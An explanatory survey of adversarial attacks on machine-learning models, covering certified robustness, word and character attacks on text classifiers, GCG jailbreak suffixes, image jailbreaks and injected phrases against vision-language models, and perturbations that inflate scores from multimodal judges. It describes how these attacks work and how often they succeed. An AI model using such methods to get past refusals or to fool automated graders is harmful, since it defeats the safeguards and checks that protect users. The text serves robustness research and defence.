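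Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker must move the picture to change that label. If f gives the most common label to a share p of the noisy copies, and p is more than half, then the label of g stays the same for every change with an L2 norm below:

R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius R is about 0.64. The proof works because moving the picture a little moves the cloud of noisy copies only a little, so the old and new clouds mostly overlap. In the worst case, a change of length r lowers Φ⁻¹(p) by r/σ. A change of 0.64 therefore lowers it from 1.28 to 0, where only half of the noisy copies get the label. The formula holds regardless of how f works or how the attacker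 searches.

Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy on ImageNet for changes with an L2 norm below 0.5, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. At the time, no other certified defence had worked on ImageNet.

That radius is small for a large picture. A change of 0.5, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 colour picture, shifts each value by about a third of a step on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The radius would have to be about 12 times larger to cover an L-infinity budget of 4 steps. According to *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022), Gaussian noise certifies only an L2 ball. Researchers have tried other kinds of noise to cover other shapes, and some have proved limits on what smoothing can achieve.

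The developer can enlarge the radius by adding more noise, but noisier copies are harder to classify, so p falls. Smoothing also needs a lot of computation, because the tester can't calculate p exactly and has to estimate it by classifying many noisy copies. The certificate therefore has a small chance of being wrong, which the tester can choose in advance. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the tester can say with 99.9% confidence that p is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of about 1.23 when σ is 0.5. With 100,000 copies, the radius rises only to about 1.9.

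A certificate guarantees only that the label stays the same, so a wrong label can be certified too. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) uses this against smoothed classifiers by looking for adversarial examples surrounded by a region in which the wrong label is certified. If the classifier got the original picture right, such an example has to lie outside that picture's certified radius. Stickers and rotations usually change a picture by far more than these radii, so the certificate doesn't cover them.

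## Attacks on text, 2016 to 2023

Gradient attacks on images make many small changes, which isn't possible with text. From 2016 on, researchers worked around this by using the gradient only to suggest which letters or words to swap, or by searching for swaps without gradients. They also needed a substitute for the perturbation budget used with images, because changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. The success rate of these attacks depends heavily on how strictly testers require the meaning to stay the same.

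### Discrete tokens and changed meanings

An attacker who adjusts a token's embedding still has to find a real token that matches it. In *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) attribute this difficulty to the non-differentiable step that turns words into numbers.

A simplified example shows why gradients that work for changing pixels can fail for choosing tokens. Suppose each token's embedding is a single number e, and the attacker wants to minimise the loss (e − 2)². The current token is at 1, and its nearest neighbours are at −3 and 6. The gradient correctly indicates that e should rise, and a pixel value could move straight to 2. If a text generator takes a small step to 1.3 and then picks the nearest token, it gets the old token back. If it jumps to 6, the next token in the right direction, the loss rises from 1 to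 16. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but the gradient still describes the loss only close to the current token.

Papernot and colleagues attacked a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative. Their program goes through a review, replacing each word with the dictionary word whose embedding lies most nearly in the direction given by the signs of the gradient, and stops when the label changes. On average it changed about 9 of 71 words, and it produced a wrong label for all 2,000 training reviews. The program had no rule about meaning or grammar, which weakens the result, because the new label is correct if the program has turned a favourable review into a hostile one.

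Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, note that two different pictures can look identical, but a reader can always tell two different texts apart. They propose limits on meaning, grammar, the number of characters changed, and how suspicious the text looks to a reader. In Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?", changing "summer's" to "winter's" breaks the limit on meaning, and changing "compare" to "compares" breaks the limit on grammar. Which limits matter depends on the attacker. Someone trying to get a plagiarised essay past a checker needs correct grammar, while a spammer may not mind a few misspellings.

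### Distracting sentences

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, avoided the problem of preserving meaning by leaving the original text alone and adding a sentence to it. They used SQuAD, a collection of 107,785 questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia, in which every answer is a stretch of text from the paragraph. Their main attack, AddSent, has four steps:

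1. Change the question so that it asks about something else, by replacing nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and names and numbers with similar ones.
2. Pick a fake answer of the same type as the real one.
3. Combine the two into a statement, using about 50 hand-written rules.
4. Have crowdworkers correct the grammar and discard any sentence that contradicts the right answer, then add the remaining sentence that does the most damage to the end of the paragraph.

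For a question about which ABC division handles domestic television distribution, the program changes "ABC" to "NBC" and "domestic" to "foreign", and produces the statement that the NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution. The statement is silly, but it doesn't change the correct answer.

Across sixteen published models, the average F1 score, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, fell from 75.4 to 36.4. When the four models that Jia and Liang studied most closely gave a wrong answer, it came from the added sentence 96.6% of the time. People's scores fell less, from 92.6 to 79.5. Most of that drop occurred because AddSent picks the worst result from up to five versions of each question, and people make occasional mistakes on any version. With one added sentence chosen at random, people scored 89.2, while the four models scored between 39.0 and 46.9.

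A second attack, AddAny, adds ten words without regard to grammar. It starts with random common words and swaps them one at a time for other common words or words from the question, keeping whichever swap most reduces the expected score. This lowered the four models' average score to 6.7. The attack needs thousands of queries per question and access to the model's probabilities. The resulting gibberish also transfers poorly to other models. Word strings built against one model reduced its score to 2.7 but left two models of a different design at about 50. The grammatical sentences built against the same model reduced those two models' scores to about 33.

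These attacks exploit the reading models' failure to react to changes that matter, whereas attacks on image classifiers exploit sensitivity to changes that don't. The reading models treated a sentence that shared words with the question as an answer to it.

Training on similar sentences raised one model's score under AddSent from 34.8 to 70.4, but it helped little against a modified attack. When Jia and Liang changed the fake answers and put the added sentence at the start of the paragraph, the model scored 39.2, compared with 34.3 without the extra training. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and the usual fake answers.

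### Character swaps chosen by gradient

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, used the gradient to decide which letter to change. Their target reads text one character at a time, with each character in one-hot form, a list of zeros with a single 1 in the position for that character. Replacing character a with character b moves the 1 from one position to another, so the estimated change in the loss is:

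∂L/∂x_b − ∂L/∂x_a

If the gradient is 0.2 for the current letter and 0.9 for a possible replacement, the swap should raise the loss by about 0.7. A text of 300 characters with an alphabet of 70 symbols has 20,700 possible single-character swaps. An attacker without gradients would have to run the model on each one, but HotFlip ranks them all after running the model once and calculating one gradient.

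One swap is often not enough, so the program uses beam search. It keeps the ten most promising partly altered texts, recalculates the gradient for each, and makes another change. It can also insert and delete characters. To preserve the meaning, it rejects any change that produces another word in the model's vocabulary, because readers can usually correct a misspelling but not a different valid word.

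HotFlip attacked a classifier that sorted news items into four topics, and it succeeded on 98.16% of the items. In a separate experiment, it changed 4.18% of the characters on average. The median accuracy of human readers fell only from 87.49% to 85.71%, so the altered items were still easy to understand. The classifier was more fragile than the readers because it built its representation of a word from the spelling, and one wrong letter could make that representation resemble that of an unrelated word.

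Adversarial training reduced the attack's success rate to 69.32% and slightly improved accuracy on ordinary news. The rate stayed high partly because training used a faster, weaker version of the attack than testing did, a problem already known from image classifiers.

Whole words were much harder to swap. Ebrahimi and colleagues required the new word to have a similar embedding and the same part of speech, and excluded very common words such as "the". Under these rules, one or two swaps changed the classifier's label for only 41 film reviews, 2% of those it had labelled correctly. Papernot's group had reported a 100% success rate on film reviews the year before, but with more swaps, a different classifier and no rule about meaning.

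### Synonym replacement

TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, replaces words with synonyms and needs only the target's scores. It first deletes each word in turn and records how far the score for the correct label falls:

I(w) = F_y(X) − F_y(X without w)

Here F_y is the score for the correct label y and X is the text. If the score for "negative" is 0.95 with the word "dreadful" and 0.60 without it, the word's importance is 0.35. A slightly longer formula applies when deleting the word changes the label.

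The program then works through the words, starting with the most important. For each word, it collects up to 50 others with similar embeddings and keeps those with the same part of speech. It tries each candidate in the text and uses a separate model, a sentence encoder, to check that the new text is still similar to the old one. If any remaining candidates change the label, the program picks the one that keeps the text closest in meaning to the original and stops. Otherwise it makes the swap that most lowers the score for the correct label and goes on to the next word. In one review it changed "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully".

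The most important target was BERT, a language model that developers then commonly adapted for classification. Changing 16.7% of the words in short film reviews reduced its accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%, using an average of 166 queries. On longer reviews, changing only 6.1% of the words reduced it from 90.9% to 13.6%. Jin and colleagues also used SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which a model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. BERT's accuracy on SNLI fell from 89.4% to 4.0%.

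Much of the attack's effect came from ranking the words. When the program replaced the same share of words at random, BERT still labelled 68.3% of the short reviews correctly. The altered texts were less effective against other models. BERT correctly labelled about 88% to 90% of the longer altered reviews that two older types of network had mislabelled.

Jin and colleagues also asked people to judge 100 altered reviews and 100 altered SNLI pairs. People gave the altered and original versions the same label for 92% of the reviews and 85% of the pairs. A small shift in meaning can change the right answer for a pair. For example, if the first sentence describes a kid running, replacing "a kid" with "a girl" in the second sentence means it no longer follows from the first.

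### Triggers that work on any input

The attacks described so far search separately for each text. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for one short string that changes the output on almost any text, much like a universal perturbation for pictures. They minimise:

average over texts t of L(ỹ, f(trigger; t))

The label ỹ is the one the attacker wants, and f(trigger; t) is the model's output when the trigger comes before t. The search starts with a repeated filler word. At each step it calculates the average gradient over a batch of texts and estimates the effect of every possible replacement token:

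(e_new − e_old) · ∇L

This applies the HotFlip estimate to embeddings. The program works from left to right, tries the best-ranked tokens at each position on the real model, and keeps the strings with the lowest loss. Wallace and colleagues also tried moving the embedding in small steps and picking the nearest token, but that version converged more slowly.

A trigger of three words, none of them expressing an opinion, reduced one classifier's accuracy on positive film reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. On SNLI pairs where the second sentence follows from the first, a single added word lowered the accuracy of three models from about 90% to 0.5% or less. The search used only two of the models, but the word it found transferred almost perfectly to the third.

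Wallace and colleagues traced this result to the training data. The people who wrote the SNLI sentences tended to use certain words when writing contradictions, and the models had learned to rely on them. The best trigger was the word most strongly associated with the "contradiction" label. Other words picked from the same statistics, without gradient search, reduced one model's accuracy to between 1.45% and 3.77%. This fits the idea that adversarial examples exploit patterns that predict the label well in the data. On pairs that were already contradictions, adding a single word lowered accuracy by only 8 to 19 points on average. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the models tend to predict that the second sentence follows from the first when the two share many words. A fixed trigger can't increase that overlap for a particular pair.

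In reading comprehension, the trigger contains the answer the attacker wants, surrounded by optimised words. One model gave exactly that answer to 48.3% of questions beginning with "who" and 31.6% of those beginning with "why". The surrounding words still worked when the researchers put in a different answer.

The third target was GPT-2, a language model that continues a text rather than assigning it a label. Wallace and colleagues therefore optimised a string of six tokens to make racist text more likely. The resulting string was nonsense, but 63 of 100 continuations were explicitly racist, as were 58% of those from a version of GPT-2 about three times as large. Later attacks on chatbots used the same main idea of searching for tokens that raise the probability of a chosen output.

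### Four interchangeable parts

By 2020 many such attacks existed, each with its own code, data and target models. In *TextAttack*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) divided each attack into four parts so that researchers could compare attacks and recombine their parts. The transformation proposes changes to the text, the constraints define which altered texts are valid, the search method selects which changes to try and keep, and the goal function determines whether the attack has succeeded. Their software library, also called TextAttack, contains 16 attacks built this way.

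The table shows four of these attacks. DeepWordBug misspells important words. The genetic attack, by Moustafa Alzantot and colleagues, keeps a population of altered texts and combines the best ones. All four can aim for any wrong label.

| Attack | Constraints | Transformation | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip, word version | Similar embedding, same part of speech, limited number of words | Swaps chosen by gradient | Beam search |
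| DeepWordBug | Number of character edits | Insert, delete, swap or replace characters | Most important words first |
| Genetic attack | Similar embedding, share of words changed, likely wording | Synonyms | Genetic algorithm |
| TextFooler | Similar embedding, same part of speech, similar sentence | Synonyms | Most important words first |

A researcher can use TextFooler against a translation program by writing a new goal, such as changing every word of the translation, and keeping the other three parts. To attack another model, a tester writes a wrapper for it, as with the image libraries, but here the wrapper accepts a list of texts.

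Morris and colleagues also used the library for adversarial training. Their film-review classifier was 77.30% accurate on ordinary text, but only 2.23% accurate under TextFooler's attack. Training on TextFooler's examples raised accuracy under attack to 29.63% but lowered accuracy on ordinary text to 61.85%. Long training on misspelled words lowered accuracy on ordinary text less, to 73.16%, but raised accuracy under TextFooler's attack only to 13.42%.

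### What happened under stricter constraints

The programs that check whether an attack meets its constraints can miss violations. Morris and colleagues asked people whether the changes made by TextFooler and the genetic attack preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's changes scored 3.28 on average and the genetic attack's 2.70, both below the researchers' minimum of 4. In one review, TextFooler had replaced "riveting" with "baffling". An automatic grammar checker found new errors in 38% of the altered texts. People also distinguished altered short reviews from real ones with 69.2% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

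These findings seem to contradict the good ratings that Jin's group obtained. Part of the reason may be that Jin's group asked whether two texts were similar, and people may call two sentences similar when they differ by only one word, even if that word changes the meaning.

Morris and colleagues then kept TextFooler's search but raised the required similarity for words and sentences to levels that matched human judgement, and rejected any change that the grammar checker flagged. Ratings for meaning rose to about 4, and people could spot the altered reviews only 58.8% of the time. The table shows the attack success rates against BERT, in per cent.

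| Texts | Original TextFooler | Stricter version |
|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 85.0 | 13.9 |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 93.2 | 5.3 |
| Short film reviews (MR) | 86.6 | 10.6 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 94.5 | 7.2 |
| Sentence pairs (MultiNLI) | 95.1 | 14.8 |

The similarity required between words had the largest effect. Removing this requirement raised the success rate on short film reviews from 10.6% to 52.9%, while removing the grammar check raised it only to 11.6%. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) reports that the stricter attack still often produces wrong verb forms, which the grammar checker misses.

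The same experiments also compared the search methods of TextFooler and the genetic attack under the same constraints. With TextFooler's constraints, the genetic search succeeded on 95.0% of short reviews and TextFooler's on 91.1%. With the stricter constraints, the figures were 12.0% and 10.6%. TextFooler's higher reported success rates therefore came from looser constraints rather than a better search. However, under its own constraints, TextFooler needed only 77 queries per text, compared with about 3,200 for the genetic algorithm.

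The low figures in the table apply only to attacks that replace words with synonyms, so they don't show that BERT was robust in general. An attacker who rewrites whole sentences has many more options, and a spammer may accept text that breaks the stricter rules. But a tester who reports a 90% success rate without checking the altered texts may be counting many cases in which the model was right to change its answer.

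### Greedy coordinate gradient search

In a chatbot, the attacker usually doesn't need to preserve an original text. They can add any string to a request, however strange it looks, so the meaning constraint largely disappears. Andy Zou and colleagues used this freedom in 2023 in Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG. *Claudini* (2026), which compares attacks of this kind, gives the loss that they minimise:

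L(x) = −Σ log p(tᵢ | context, x, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

The tokens t₁, t₂, … are the target text that the attacker wants the model to produce. The added string is x, and the context is everything else in the prompt. The loss is low when the model gives every target token a high probability, given the ones before it. For example, if the three tokens of a harmless target have probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the loss is about 1.02. If a new string raises the first probability to 0.9, the loss falls to about 0.43.

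The algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Calculate the gradient of the loss for the one-hot form of every token in the string.
2. Use it to shortlist, for each position, the replacement tokens that should lower the loss most.
3. Make a random sample of new strings, each with one token replaced from the shortlist.
4. Run the model on each new string to get its actual loss.
5. Keep the string with the lowest loss and start again.

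In greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a coordinate is one position in the string. The search is greedy because it always takes the best candidate available now, even if a worse one would lead to a better result later. HotFlip and the universal triggers had used the same kind of gradient estimate, but GCG shortlists tokens at every position at once, whereas the trigger search worked from left to right.

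The fourth step is necessary because the gradient estimate is often wrong for a change as large as a whole token. The gradient only has to put some useful swaps on the shortlist. Checking the candidates, usually 512 at each of 500 steps, makes the method slow. On hardware that evaluates 100 strings a second, these 256,000 evaluations would take about 43 minutes, whereas TextFooler needed only 166 queries for a short film review.

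Even so, it covers very little of the search space. A string of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 has about 640,000 neighbours that differ in one position, and the 512 candidates are less than 0.1% of them. There are about 10⁹⁰ possible strings of that length.

### Disputes over the 2023 results

In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues added optimised strings to requests that chatbots normally refuse. They reported that the attack often worked on open models, whose gradients they could calculate, and that some strings also worked on commercial chatbots they could only query. Developers have since replaced the models they tested, so the results are mainly of historical interest. The same year, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues warned that text attacks were too weak to show whether a chatbot was robust.

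Later researchers disputed how well the strings transfer. A string closely fitted to one model may depend on details other models lack, as happened with iterative attacks on images and with the gibberish added to SQuAD paragraphs. Success on several chatbots is also weak evidence that a string will work on their next versions.

How to score successes is also in dispute, because the loss measures the probability of one exact wording. It rewards replies that open with agreement but contain nothing useful, and it can penalise a reply that gives the attacker everything they wanted, but in different words. Testers can make the same mistakes if they count replies as successes based on their opening words or on whether they lack typical refusal phrases.

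In 2025, Nasr and colleagues still considered gradient attacks on language models unreliable. They add that small changes in wording can shift a model's behaviour in large and unpredictable ways. The attacks also need careful tuning, and skilled people routinely do better by trial and error. Nasr and colleagues generally recommend methods that work directly on text, such as having another language model write the attacks. Gradient attacks can still succeed. Against RPO, a defence that adds an optimised instruction to the prompt, their gradient attack had a success rate of 96%, close to the 98% of their reinforcement-learning attack. Some of the weakness may also come from the particular algorithms, since the AI agents in *Claudini* developed versions that outperformed GCG and more than 30 related methods.

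## Adversarial images for vision-language models, 2021 to 2026

A vision-language model accepts pictures as well as text and replies in text. An attacker can make the same tiny changes to its input pictures that work on image classifiers, without searching for tokens. By 2026, researchers could slightly alter pictures to make leading commercial models describe them as something else. The evidence that such changes can make an unfamiliar model give one particular reply is much weaker.

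### A written label that fools CLIP

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into a vector, which is a list of numbers. OpenAI trained the two encoders together so that a picture and its caption get similar vectors. To classify a picture, a program compares its vector with the vectors of texts such as "a photo of an apple" and picks the closest. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

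In 2021, Gabriel Goh and colleagues at OpenAI stuck a handwritten "iPod" label on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. They called this a typographic attack. They also found units in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which helps explain why a word can outweigh the object next to it. Reading text is usually useful to CLIP because captions often repeat the words on a sign or package. The attack needs no gradients or queries, and the label is plainly visible.

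### How a picture reaches the language model

Many vision-language models contain an image encoder like CLIP's. Jain and colleagues divide the processing into three stages:

Z_i = E_i(X_i), Z_joint = f(Z_1, …, Z_n), Y = g(Z_joint)

Each input X_i, such as a picture or a question, has its own encoder E_i. The function f combines the encoded inputs, and g generates the reply Y. In a common design, the image encoder splits a 224-by-224-pixel picture into 196 square patches and computes a vector for each. A small connecting network converts these vectors to the format of token embeddings, and the language model processes them together with the embeddings of the user's words.

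Image vectors, unlike token embeddings, do not come from a fixed list, so a small change to the pixels gives the language model slightly different but still valid input. An attacker with white-box access can calculate how each pixel value affects the probability of a chosen reply, then adjust the pixels with projected gradient descent, as in attacks on classifiers. Rounding the pixel values when the image is saved disturbs the attack much less than replacing an embedding with a real token does, and attackers can prepare for it by adding a little noise during the search.

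In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that altered images could make open vision-language models produce abusive text. They also warned that the text attacks of the time were weak, because those attacks usually failed on test cases where brute-force search had already found a successful adversarial text. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a stronger text attack, appeared later that year.

Also in 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues optimised a single image to make a model more likely to produce a small set of harmful sentences. With that image, the model also followed various harmful instructions unrelated to those sentences, so the image had apparently weakened its refusals more generally.

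### Shifting features, forcing a reply and adding text

The simplest optimised attack changes only what the image encoder reports. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DarkLLM*, give a standard loss for making a picture x resemble a target picture x_t:

minimise 1 − cos( E(x + δ), E(x_t) ) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Suppose each vector has two numbers, with (1, 0) for the original picture and (0, 1) for the target. If a small change to the picture moves its vector to (0.6, 0.8), the loss falls from 1 to 0.2. An attacker who will accept any wrong description instead minimises cos( E(x + δ), E(x) ), which moves the picture's vector away from its original position. Neither calculation involves the language model, so an attacker needs only an encoder that resembles the attacked model's.

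To force a particular reply, the attacker has to include the language model:

minimise the average over questions q of −Σ log p( tᵢ | x + δ, q, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁ ), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The tokens t₁, t₂, … are the chosen reply. Greedy Coordinate Gradient uses the same loss but changes a string of text. The attacker averages over questions because the user may ask anything about the picture. *VisInject* (Liu and Lao, 2026) drew one of 60 harmless questions at random for each step and added up the losses of two to four models.

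An attacker can also put readable instructions in the image, as Goh's group did with a single word. This requires no gradients, and there is usually no limit on how much the pixels can change, because the text has to be legible. Success depends on whether the model reads the text and acts on it.

### Jailbreaks that failed to transfer

In 2024, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether optimised image jailbreaks transfer between more than 40 open vision-language models. They counted a jailbreak as successful if the model gave a helpful answer to a harmful request. The images reliably jailbroke the models used to make them but had little or no effect on others. Sharing an image encoder or language model did not noticeably improve transfer. Jailbreaks transferred partially between near-copies, such as versions of the same model saved at different points in training, and transfer improved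 when the researchers optimised the images against a larger group of models very similar to the target.

Later results seem to show the opposite. In *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) altered 1,000 pictures to make closed models describe each as a different, chosen picture. They used five open models as surrogates and an L-infinity budget of 16 on a 0-to-255 scale. Each target model wrote one short sentence about the altered picture and another about the chosen one. A judge model rated their similarity from 0 to 1, and the attack counted as a success if the rating was above 0.5.

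The table shows the percentage success rates of PRAF-Attack and four earlier methods, and the average time each takes to make one image.

| Method | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 | Claude 4.7 | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnyAttack | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Microseconds |
| M-Attack | 68.1 | 23.0 | 27.9 | 52.7 | 105 s |
| FOA | 71.2 | 27.6 | 32.1 | 59.1 | 245 s |
| MPCAttack | 87.9 | 38.3 | 62.5 | 72.4 | 85 s |
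| PRAF-Attack | 92.5 | 60.8 | 70.2 | 76.5 | 109 s |

Earlier methods matched only the encoder's final output. PRAF-Attack also matches inner layers, choosing the ones whose gradients agree best with the overall goal. It starts with a coarse version of the target picture and then adds detail. In a smaller test with 100 pairs, leaving out the inner layers reduced the average success rate from 81.4% to 62.8%, and the rate on GPT-5.4 from 69% to 36%. GPT-5.4 resisted the attack better than GPT-4o, but Claude 4.7 resisted it slightly less well than Claude 4.6.

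These rates measure only a coarse change of subject. The judge was told to ignore fine details, and the average similarity on GPT-5.4 was only 0.49. A user who asked several follow-up questions might notice that something was wrong, but judging a one-sentence description can't test for that.

Success rates also differ widely between papers. Sun and colleagues report 60% for AnyAttack on GPT-4o, compared with 0.9% in the table. Part of the difference is that they must have counted similarity scores below 0.5 as successes. If 60% of the pictures had scored at least 0.5, the average similarity would have been at least 0.30, but they report 0.22. The choice of weights may matter even more, since the four published versions of AnyAttack they tested had success rates between 7% and 60%.

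### Disrupting a reply and injecting one

Liu and Lao argue that papers on universal image attacks often combine disruption and injection in one success rate. A reply is disrupted if it differs from the model's reply to the original picture, and injected if it contains what the attacker wanted the model to write. Disruption alone harms a user who needs a correct description, but an attacker who wants to send the user to a particular web address needs injection.

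To measure the two separately, they chose seven target phrases, including a web address, an advertisement and a false claim about an election. For each phrase, they optimised a picture to force that phrase as a reply. AnyAttack's generator then turned each picture into a faint perturbation, with a budget of 16, which they added to seven ordinary images. Four small open models answered harmless questions about the original and altered images, which gave 6,615 pairs of answers.

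A program that compared wording found that 66.4% of the answers had changed. A judge model called the change substantial or complete in 46.6% of pairs. But only 50 answers (0.756%) contained anything related to the target phrase, and only two contained the phrase itself. Disruption, as measured by wording, was therefore about 88 times as common as injection, even with the broadest definition of injection.

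In the clearest success, a model asked to transcribe an altered screenshot of computer code instead described a web browser and included the attacker's address. In a weaker case, the phrase was a request for a card number, and the model described a shipping bill as a payment receipt with an account number. The attack worked better on pictures that already contained documents or code, although a screenshot of a chat produced no injections.

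The low injection rate applies to this two-stage method and does not show that images can rarely force a reply. Liu and Lao cite earlier direct attacks that forced chosen web addresses into captions with budgets as small as 1 out of 255. A change of model did not cause the low rate, because they tested the same models they had used to optimise the images. Much of the phrase was probably lost when AnyAttack's generator converted the image into a perturbation. Liu and Lao checked their judge against another language model but not against people.

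They also found that disruption rose from 50.0% with two surrogates to 66.2% with three and 74.7% with four. They attribute the increase to the larger group, but it is mostly because BLIP-2, which never changed its answers, went from half of the tests to a third and then a quarter. If the other models had changed every answer, the rates would have been 50%, 67% and 75%.

Bai, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Answer It or Not?*, provide a more direct comparison because they scored one set of perturbations in both ways. To protect privacy, they altered photographs to make a model answer "Unknown" to questions about private details, such as a name or an age, while still answering ordinary questions correctly. At each step, their program either pushed the answer to a private question towards "Unknown" or kept the answer to an ordinary question close to the original. The perturbation budget was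 again 16.

On BLIP-2, the model used to make the images, 93.1% of the private answers changed and 93.0% became "Unknown", while 92.4% of ordinary answers stayed nearly the same. On InstructBLIP, a closely related model that was not used to make them, 53.8% of the private answers changed but only 9.6% became "Unknown". A different loss raised the share that became "Unknown" to 17.3%. Changing an answer therefore transferred much more easily than forcing a particular one, even between similar models.

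The table sets these results beside those in the transfer dispute.

| Attack | Models tested | Success criterion | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schaeffer's image jailbreaks | Open models not used to make the pictures | Helpful answer to a harmful request | Little or none |
| PRAF-Attack | Six closed models | Description resembles that of a chosen picture | 60.8% to 92.5% |
| VisInject | Four open models also used as surrogates | Wording changes | 66.4% |
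| VisInject | The same | Chosen phrase appears | 0.030% |
| Bai's privacy images | InstructBLIP | Answer changes | 53.8% |
| Bai's privacy images | InstructBLIP | Answer becomes "Unknown" | 9.6% |

Schaeffer's negative result and the high rates on closed models can therefore both be right. To change a description, an attack has to alter features that many encoders share, and the language model then describes what it receives as usual. A jailbreak has to overcome the language model's training to refuse, and the optimised image may do this through details specific to one model. This explanation is plausible but untested, since the studies also differ in their models and optimisation methods.

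### Harmful requests written in pictures

Jailbreaks that use readable text don't depend on such details, and they do transfer to closed models. Gallivanone, Khodadadi and colleagues (2026) made 47,524 image-prompt pairs in *PHANTOM*, using six open models and five published attack methods. Three methods, MML, FC-Attack and CS-DJ, put the harmful request into the image as text, for example in a flowchart. BAP alters the image and the prompt together, and IDEATOR works over several conversation turns.

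The researchers ran 1,100 examples of each method on every model they tested. For five of those models, the table shows the percentage of examples that an automated judge scored as successful.

| Model | BAP | IDEATOR | MML | FC-Attack | CS-DJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 49 | 38 | 85 | 71 | 83 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 44 | 33 | 3 | 63 | 75 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39 | 26 | 15 | 67 | 78 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38 | 53 | 43 | 37 | 66 |
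| Gemma-4-26B | 22 | 27 | 96 | 19 | 51 |

Gallivanone and colleagues conclude that attacks with text in the picture work best, which is true on average but with large exceptions. MML succeeded on 96% of attempts against Gemma, otherwise one of the most robust models in the test, but on only 3% against Claude Opus 4.7. A tester who used only one method could get almost any ranking of the models, depending on the method.

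The percentages probably don't measure how often an attacker would get something useful. Current models often mix harmful content with harmless explanation, which makes a yes-or-no judgement difficult. Gallivanone and colleagues therefore use the rates to compare models under one judge, not as absolute measures of harm.

### Controlling a generator with written instructions

The perturbation networks of 2017 needed separate training for each target label. DarkLLM, the system built by Sun and colleagues, instead takes a written instruction that describes the desired effect. It makes a perturbation in four steps:

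1. A small language model reads the instruction and puts one of several special markers in its reply, depending on the kind of attack.
2. The program takes the language model's internal vector for that marker, which also reflects the details of the instruction.
3. A second network turns this vector and some random noise into a perturbation within the budget.
4. The program adds the perturbation to a picture.

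The researchers trained both networks to lower the feature losses, which they computed on open surrogate encoders. The second network never receives the picture itself, so its perturbation has to work on any picture.

The larger version of DarkLLM, with a budget of 16, made five closed models give the chosen description in 58.6% to 67.7% of cases. M-Attack, which searches separately for each picture, reached 63% to 89% on the same models. DarkLLM is less effective but can reuse its training for new targets. Sun and colleagues write that a larger language model consistently improved the results, but the success rate on GPT-4.1 fell from 67.6% to 64.6%. Judging by the percentages, the test probably used about 100 pictures, too few for a three-point difference to mean much.

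With a perturbation budget of 12, DarkLLM's untargeted attacks succeeded in 76.5% of classification tests on CLIP models but only about 19% of captioning tests. DarkLLM also attacked segmentation models, which outline the object a user points to. With a budget of 10, it reduced the average overlap between SAM 2's outlines and the correct ones from 57.2% to 20.2% on one standard image set.

The written instructions make the generator easier to use. The reported tests show that it can follow descriptions of new targets, but they cover only kinds of attack that the researchers had trained it to perform, so they don't show whether it can invent a new kind on request.

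### Models as judges of images

Developers also use vision-language models to grade pictures, for example to check whether an image generator has followed its prompt. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether small changes to a picture could raise its grade. The tests used 750 generated pictures, two open models as judges and six ways of asking for a score. The attacker could change only the picture, within a budget of 8.

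Their attack, MGSIA, breaks the prompt into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a certain object is present, and minimises:

−average over questions q of log p( "Yes" | x + δ, q ) + λ · average over p of ‖h(x + δ, p) − μ_p‖²

The first term makes "Yes" more likely. In the second, h is the model's internal vector just before it gives a score under scoring method p, and μ_p is the average of that vector for pictures that scored well. The constant λ balances the two terms. The table shows average scores out of 100 before and after the attack.

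| Scoring method | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| VQAScore (one yes-or-no question) | 63.0 → 98.6 | 75.4 → 89.0 |
| DSG (several yes-or-no questions) | 87.4 → 98.1 | 82.4 → 96.6 |
| TIFA (several questions, some multiple-choice) | 84.8 → 94.0 | 87.8 → 96.6 |
| VIEScore (direct rating) | 89.2 → 89.9 | 82.0 → 93.2 |
| T2I-CompBench++ (direct rating) | 84.3 → 88.3 | 83.4 → 94.6 |
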